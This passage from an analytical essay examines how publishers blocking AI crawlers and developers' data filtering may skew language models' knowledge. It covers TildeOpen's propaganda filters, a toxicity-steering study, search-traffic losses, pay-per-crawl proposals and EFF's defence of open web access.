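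Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to provide information about their training data. Bergmanis and colleagues disclose more about their training data than most commercial developers. They name the corpora they used, describe each filter and give the number of tokens in every language. But they don't break the text down by type of source, such as news, government pages and state media, which anyone testing premise 5 would need. They also didn't run their own crawler, so they relied on the corpora's compilers to respect opt-outs.

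Premise 5 is still neither proven nor disproven for commercial models. It fits FineWeb better, because FineWeb's published filters include nothing to restore lost news, and the share of highly rated news fell.

### Whose agenda a filter serves

The main objection to filtering for propaganda is that whoever chooses the filter imposes an agenda too. TildeOpen's method would work just as well for a government that wanted the opposite result. A Russian developer could blacklist exiled newspapers, sort the remaining text into 200 topics and delete the topics where critics are most common. It could justify this in a similar way, by saying that foreign governments have polluted the discussion.

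Filters can also do unintended political harm. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research showing that rules for removing "undesirable" web text disproportionately exclude text by and about minorities. TildeOpen's developers dropped Russian text about LGBT people to keep out hateful material, but this presumably also removed anything gay Russians had published about their own lives.

Text that developers leave uncorrected is also skewed, because Russia's criminal law filtered the Russian text before any crawler arrived and publishers' blocks have filtered the English news. Even routine technical decisions change which sources appear most often in the training data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls at once, the text that survived from one older crawl was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They instead removed duplicates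 within each crawl separately, which worked better but allows a heavily archived page, such as RT's article about Ukrainian laboratories, to count once for every crawl that collected it.

This reply shows that developers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't justify any particular choice. The objection is much stronger against TildeOpen's topic filter than against its sanctions list. The EU's ban on RT is public, and RT's French arm challenged it in court and lost. A Russian blogger whose posts fell into a deleted topic can't find out and has no court to appeal to. Publishing the deleted topics and testing the model with and without them would answer part of the objection.

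### Keeping some bad text on purpose

Removing bad text may also make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models, with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which finds the internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushes the model away from that activity as it writes. The toxicity scores below run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

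| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The benefit from steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

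The experiment tested only toxicity, so it doesn't show that developers should leave propaganda in and correct for it later. A model can often recognise abuse from the words alone, but a slanted history of a province may contain no suspicious words. A model can also stop being rude without learning any new facts, but to stop repeating one government's account of a war, it must have learned another. The experiment kept the amount of clean text constant, whereas blocking crawlers reduces it.

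Labelling might be a better use of bad text. Li, Chen and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier method in which developers keep toxic passages in the corpus but mark them as toxic, then ask the trained model for non-toxic text. The earlier method cut the toxicity score from 41.4 to about 20, though it made little difference on a second test. Developers could similarly label pages by type of publisher, so that a model might learn to connect a claim with the state media that make it, but the label would be wrong for copies of state media articles on, for example, a machinery manufacturer's website.

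## The opposing view: worse models lose value, and blocking can pay for good work

Developers can correct a skewed training mix, but filtering takes work and licences cost money. A model that gives worse answers is worth less, though, so developers have a commercial reason to filter and to pay for good sources. Publishers who block crawlers defend the practice by arguing that AI companies take the readers whose visits pay for reporting, so a web that stays open to crawlers will end up with less good work to crawl.

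Felix Simon, who doubts that blocking does much harm, comes closest to making the commercial argument, but the ability to filter, which he described to Fast Company, doesn't give developers a reason to do it. Ezra Eeman, who directs AI work at WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, suggested a sales pitch that adds a motive: "We are in 80% of answers. We're always there. You need us." Abu-Fadel (2026) calls the pitch hypothetical in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. It works only if a developer would be worse off without the publisher.

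Blocking has more prominent defenders. The economist Joseph Stiglitz says that AI "is basically stealing information from legacy media", which then lacks the money and incentive to produce more (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade*). The trade body Digital Content Next argues in *DCN InContext* (2026) that AI answers consistently reduce clicks and that AI services send far too few visits to replace them.

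### What the commercial argument assumes

For lost customers to force a repair, four things have to be true:

1. Users notice the fault.
2. They trace it to the model.
3. They have a better alternative.
4. The repair costs the developer less than the customers it would otherwise lose.

A developer might also act because its own staff found the fault, or because a large customer or a regulator complained, but those people have to notice it too.

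Suppose blocking has damaged a model's knowledge of local politics and a few disputed public questions, and one question in 200 touches those topics. Suppose the model now gets 30% of those questions wrong that it would once have got right. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points:

```
1/200 × 30% = 0.15%
```

Someone who asks ten questions a day would get five or six extra wrong answers a year, out of 3,650. Most people would not notice, especially since they didn't know the answers when they asked.

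A general benchmark probably wouldn't detect the change either. A model that used to score 90% would make one or two more mistakes on a test of 1,000 questions, while chance alone can easily move its score by a percentage point. A tester would need roughly 300,000 randomly chosen questions for each model to tell the damaged one from the undamaged one. A hundred questions on the affected topics would be enough, but the tester would first have to suspect those topics.

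The harm to the public could still be large. If a service answered a billion questions a day, an extra 1.5 million of those answers would be wrong, and the developer would bear almost none of the harm.

Customers notice coding errors because the program fails, and they know which tool wrote it. A hospital can test a medical assistant before buying it, and risks lawsuits if it doesn't. Commercial pressure should therefore push AI companies to fix code and medicine first and disputed politics last. The small compliance gap that Fan and colleagues measured was most consistent in medicine, where buyers are likely to check. A fix for slant is harder to sell, because users who agree with a slanted answer have no complaint.

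### Whether users blame the model and leave

Links to sources may make it harder for users to trace a fault, though they ought to make it easier. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search did. References nevertheless made people trust the AI results more.

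Switching to another chatbot may not help either. Many developers start with Common Crawl's data, so one publisher's block can leave the same gap in several models. Licensing deals create differences between models, but a customer comparing two chatbots can't tell which one was trained on better newspapers.

Users can also go back to the original sources. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) argue in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* that people keep visiting the sites behind a chatbot's answers because the chatbot makes mistakes and they can't fully rely on it. This effect depends on people knowing that the answers are unreliable, and it weakens as the answers improve.

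There is little evidence that any developer has lost customers because of bad audit results. In the year when the rate of repeated false claims in NewsGuard's audits nearly doubled, ChatGPT's monthly reach among American desktop households rose from 4.6% to a peak of nearly 8%, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026). The paper also cites a November 2026 report by OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

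Growth in chatbot use despite errors is a poor test of the commercial argument, because use might have grown faster with fewer errors, and most people never ask the kind of question NewsGuard tests. A better test would take an audit that found large differences between chatbots and check whether the worst performers lost customers to the best ones over the following months.

### The price of a repair

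The fourth premise is easier to believe, at least for large companies. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could recover the cost of a $20 million licence by keeping 0.2% of revenue it would otherwise lose. But one licence restores only one publisher's work to the training data, and a developer has cheaper ways to prevent complaints. It can make the chatbot search the web more often, add a warning or decline to answer. Each may satisfy customers without changing the training mix.

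Competition weakens the incentive further. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that a monopolist would avoid taking too much of publishers' readership because it would depend on their future reporting, while competing AI companies might ignore the effect on that reporting. In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) derives a similar result from a mathematical model of AI search. The model centers on the share of a page's value that an AI service keeps instead of returning to the publisher as visits.

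In Peyronnet's illustrative example, a single AI service that plans for the long run keeps 54% of the value. Five competing services each keep 69%, because each bears the full cost of keeping less but gets only a fifth of the benefit. If services keep more than 74%, publishers can't afford to replace ageing pages, and the crawlable web gradually disappears. The example shows how developers could all depend on good sources and still not protect them, though its percentages aren't estimates of what AI services keep today.

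### How AI answers could shrink the supply

Opening every newspaper to crawlers would not help much if the newspapers had stopped reporting. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, publishers depend on advertising revenue and choose how much true and false news to produce. False news is cheaper to produce, and some readers can't tell it is false. AI and digital platforms take some of the time readers would otherwise spend on publishers' sites.

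Suppose that part rises from 20% to 40%, two values the economists use in an illustration. The share of time readers spend on publishers' sites then falls by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. With the economists' other illustrative values, the production of new reporting also falls by a quarter at first.

The loss of visits doesn't change the mix of true and false news in this model, because both kinds depend on visits. What matters for the mix is the share of readers who can recognise a false story (ω) and the cost of a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one (θ). If all readers value news equally, the condition for publishers to produce only true news simplifies to:

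```
ω + θ > 1
```

If 70% of readers can recognise a false story and a false story costs 40% as much to produce as a true one, the sum is 1.1 and nobody produces false news. If AI tools cut that cost to 20%, the sum falls to 0.9, and false stories make up about two-thirds of new output at the economists' illustrative settings. In the model, therefore, lost traffic mainly leads to missing knowledge, while skew comes mainly from cheaper fabrication. In practice, lost traffic could cause skew too, because it hurts a newspaper that depends on advertising more than a government-funded outlet.

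In Peyronnet's model, blocking itself is another source of skew. For example, full search traffic might earn an excellent publisher $100 and one half as good $50. Closing their sites to AI crawlers would bring in $60 and $30 from subscriptions and licences, but would cost each of them $30. If an AI service keeps 72% of a page's value, the two publishers earn $28 and $14 by staying open, or $30 and nothing by closing, so the excellent publisher closes and the other stays open. The best sources can therefore leave first even if nobody has an agenda, because AI answers took revenue from them.

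### How much traffic publishers have lost

Publishers report steep losses of search traffic. Google search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat cited in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar loss at one large publisher. Abu-Fadel also reports that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure is a worst case, which DMG Media had good reason to show a regulator.

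*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows American visits to top news sites falling from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. There was a presidential election in November 2024, so some decline was likely anyway.

None of these figures separates AI from other causes. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that people had for some time been losing the habit of going straight to news sites, and that AI is not the root cause. Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to 30 large newspapers were already falling before Google launched its AI Overviews in May 2024, while visits from search held steady. Both fell afterwards, but Google also changed its search rankings that August.

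The clearest estimate of AI's own effect comes from Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. Google had made AI Overviews standard in the United States but not yet in Germany or France. Search visits to the English articles fell about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. (Peyronnet quotes an earlier estimate of about 15% from the same researchers.)

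The 5% is an average that includes many readers who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If Americans accounted for the whole decline, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The American figure is probably lower, because other countries also got AI Overviews before the study period ended. News sites could lose more or less than an encyclopedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study in which AI Overviews increased commenting on Reddit, which Google's summaries often link to.

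Chatbots send even fewer readers to websites than search does. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting an email. Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google. Households made about 39% fewer conventional searches five to seven months after they began using ChatGPT, though they chose when to start, and other changes in their lives may have contributed.

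It is less clear that lost traffic has already reduced reporting. Zhao and Berman found no drop in newspapers' editorial job postings, and their share of new postings rose. But the study focuses on the period before AI Overviews, and Flynn and Fischer write that falling traffic is now causing layoffs.

### What a block is worth in a negotiation

If AI answers reduce the income that pays for reporting, publishers can block crawlers and charge for access. According to Pachal, People Inc. blocks unauthorised bots and generally admits legitimate ones under a licence. Payment for crawling would automate this. The publisher would set a price for each page request, and crawlers would have to pay it to get the page.

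Publishers would have to charge in a way that suits how AI companies use their articles. Suppose a newspaper spends $2,000 investigating a chemical spill and charges one cent per request. It needs 200,000 paid requests to recover the cost, but a training crawler has to fetch the story only once. Chen and colleagues found that several AI services also reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another, so a thousand answers might earn the newspaper one cent. Charging per answer, or licensing continuing access to new articles, would do more to support reporting.

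Payment for crawling is still mostly experimental. Google is testing payments with publishers, and Pachal lists pay-per-crawl and pay-per-use among "emerging" business models. He advises publishers to stop expecting money for training data, because few have archives large enough to matter to an AI company, and only about 40% of 94 public deals include training rights.

Charging developers for text could also make the skew worse. Agenda-driven sources would presumably keep giving their text away, while a developer that refused to pay would collect even less from everyone else. Peyronnet adds that a high price doesn't prove high quality. Payment favours good work only if developers can judge what a page is worth and refuse to pay more than that.

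The two halves of the opposing view are in tension. If, as Simon suspects, models barely get worse when publishers leave, publishers have little to bargain with. But if the decline is large enough to make developers pay, blocking does make models less reliable until then. Separating training from retrieval makes the two halves easier to reconcile. Older facts survive in copies and archives, but a chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news needs reporting from this morning.

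A lone publisher has little leverage in either case because its share of the web is tiny. Any publisher that stays open can also benefit from higher prices won by those that block, while gaining the visits they lose. Fan and colleagues found that test scores hardly changed when 1,158 news publishers were left out of the training data. Even a large coalition might therefore have trouble showing a developer that its models would be worse without the coalition's text. Peyronnet recommends collective bargaining because a group that includes many small sites could withdraw enough text to matter.

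Blocking can also lose a publisher visits straight away. The 7% loss that Zhao and Berman measured was clear only among the 50 largest news sites, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. The publishers with the most bargaining power therefore seem to lose the most visits when they use it by blocking crawlers, at least for a few months.

Hidden scrapers weaken every publisher's bargaining position, because a developer doesn't need to negotiate for text it can buy from someone else. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) cites one estimate that outside scrapers and data brokers form a $1 billion industry. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill against stealth crawlers on news sites, and the bill then awaited the governor's signature. British publishers back a similar bill, but it is unlikely to become law without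 the government's support.

### The case for keeping the web open

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks these efforts threaten automated access to public pages, which it considers more valuable than publishers' income. In a June 2026 post that Techdirt republished, EFF's Tori Noble argues that journalists, researchers and watchdogs rely on this access, for instance to find security flaws and investigate discrimination. People with disabilities also use tools that depend on it.

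Noble mainly objects to two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. One would let sites state in robots.txt that they refuse AI training, AI-generated answers or AI search, and some countries might make those refusals legally binding. The other would have bots prove their identity cryptographically. Noble supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but warns that sites could use these identity checks to admit only approved bots and charge for approval. EFF says the proposals would give site owners "veto power over a wide range of important uses".

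This objection is much stronger against blocking every bot by default than against blocking a few named crawlers. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot doesn't block a university researcher's own crawler. Verified identities might even help that researcher, since a site could admit known researchers without admitting impostors. In the post, Noble calls publishers' economic worries understandable but proposes no other way to pay for reporting.

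Noble also warns that paid access would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't afford it. Some archives are already losing access. EFF reported in March that The New York Times had begun blocking the Internet Archive with measures that go beyond robots.txt. In Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, a Times spokesperson said the paper blocked the Archive because its Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to Times articles without authorisation. Techdirt replied that the block won't stop AI training but will make part of the historical record disappear.

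Blocks meant to protect reporting can make other people's reporting harder. An analysis in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* found that 241 news sites in nine countries block at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Many belong to one company, USA Today Co., so a single corporate decision can remove hundreds of towns' newspapers from the record. EFF points out that an archived page is often the only evidence of how an article originally read. In *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, a journalist in a part of New York with little local news says their work depends heavily on archived material.

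### Whether publishers owe AI users anything

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer because a newspaper blocked a crawler, most of the responsibility belongs to the developer, because it chose to sell an answer without a good source and could have said that it lacked one. The newspaper never promised to supply the chatbot, and a person who feels let down by the newspaper can usually still read its site, sometimes for a fee.

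Publishers can't dismiss the matter entirely, since many claim to serve the public and ask for legal protection on that basis. If a newspaper knows a false story about a vaccine is spreading and has published a correction, it has some reason to let search crawlers read the correction. The reason is stronger when no other outlet has the facts and sharing them costs little. But this doesn't oblige the newspaper to donate its archive for training as well. Eeman suggests a similar compromise, in which publishers protect their premium journalism but let AI systems read what is already free.

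The free-rider problem also limits this duty. If one newspaper's block barely changes a model, that newspaper can hardly be blamed for the model's slant. A group that controls hundreds of titles bears more responsibility, particularly where its papers are the only local ones.

Public broadcasters have the weakest case for blocking because taxpayers or licence-fee payers have already paid for their reporting, and many of these broadcasters depend little on advertising. Li and colleagues also found that text from independent public broadcasters had almost vanished from a large English corpus. A broadcaster could reasonably object to giving private companies free material, or fear that a chatbot will garble its reports under its name. It could address both concerns by charging large developers and giving archives and university laboratories free access.
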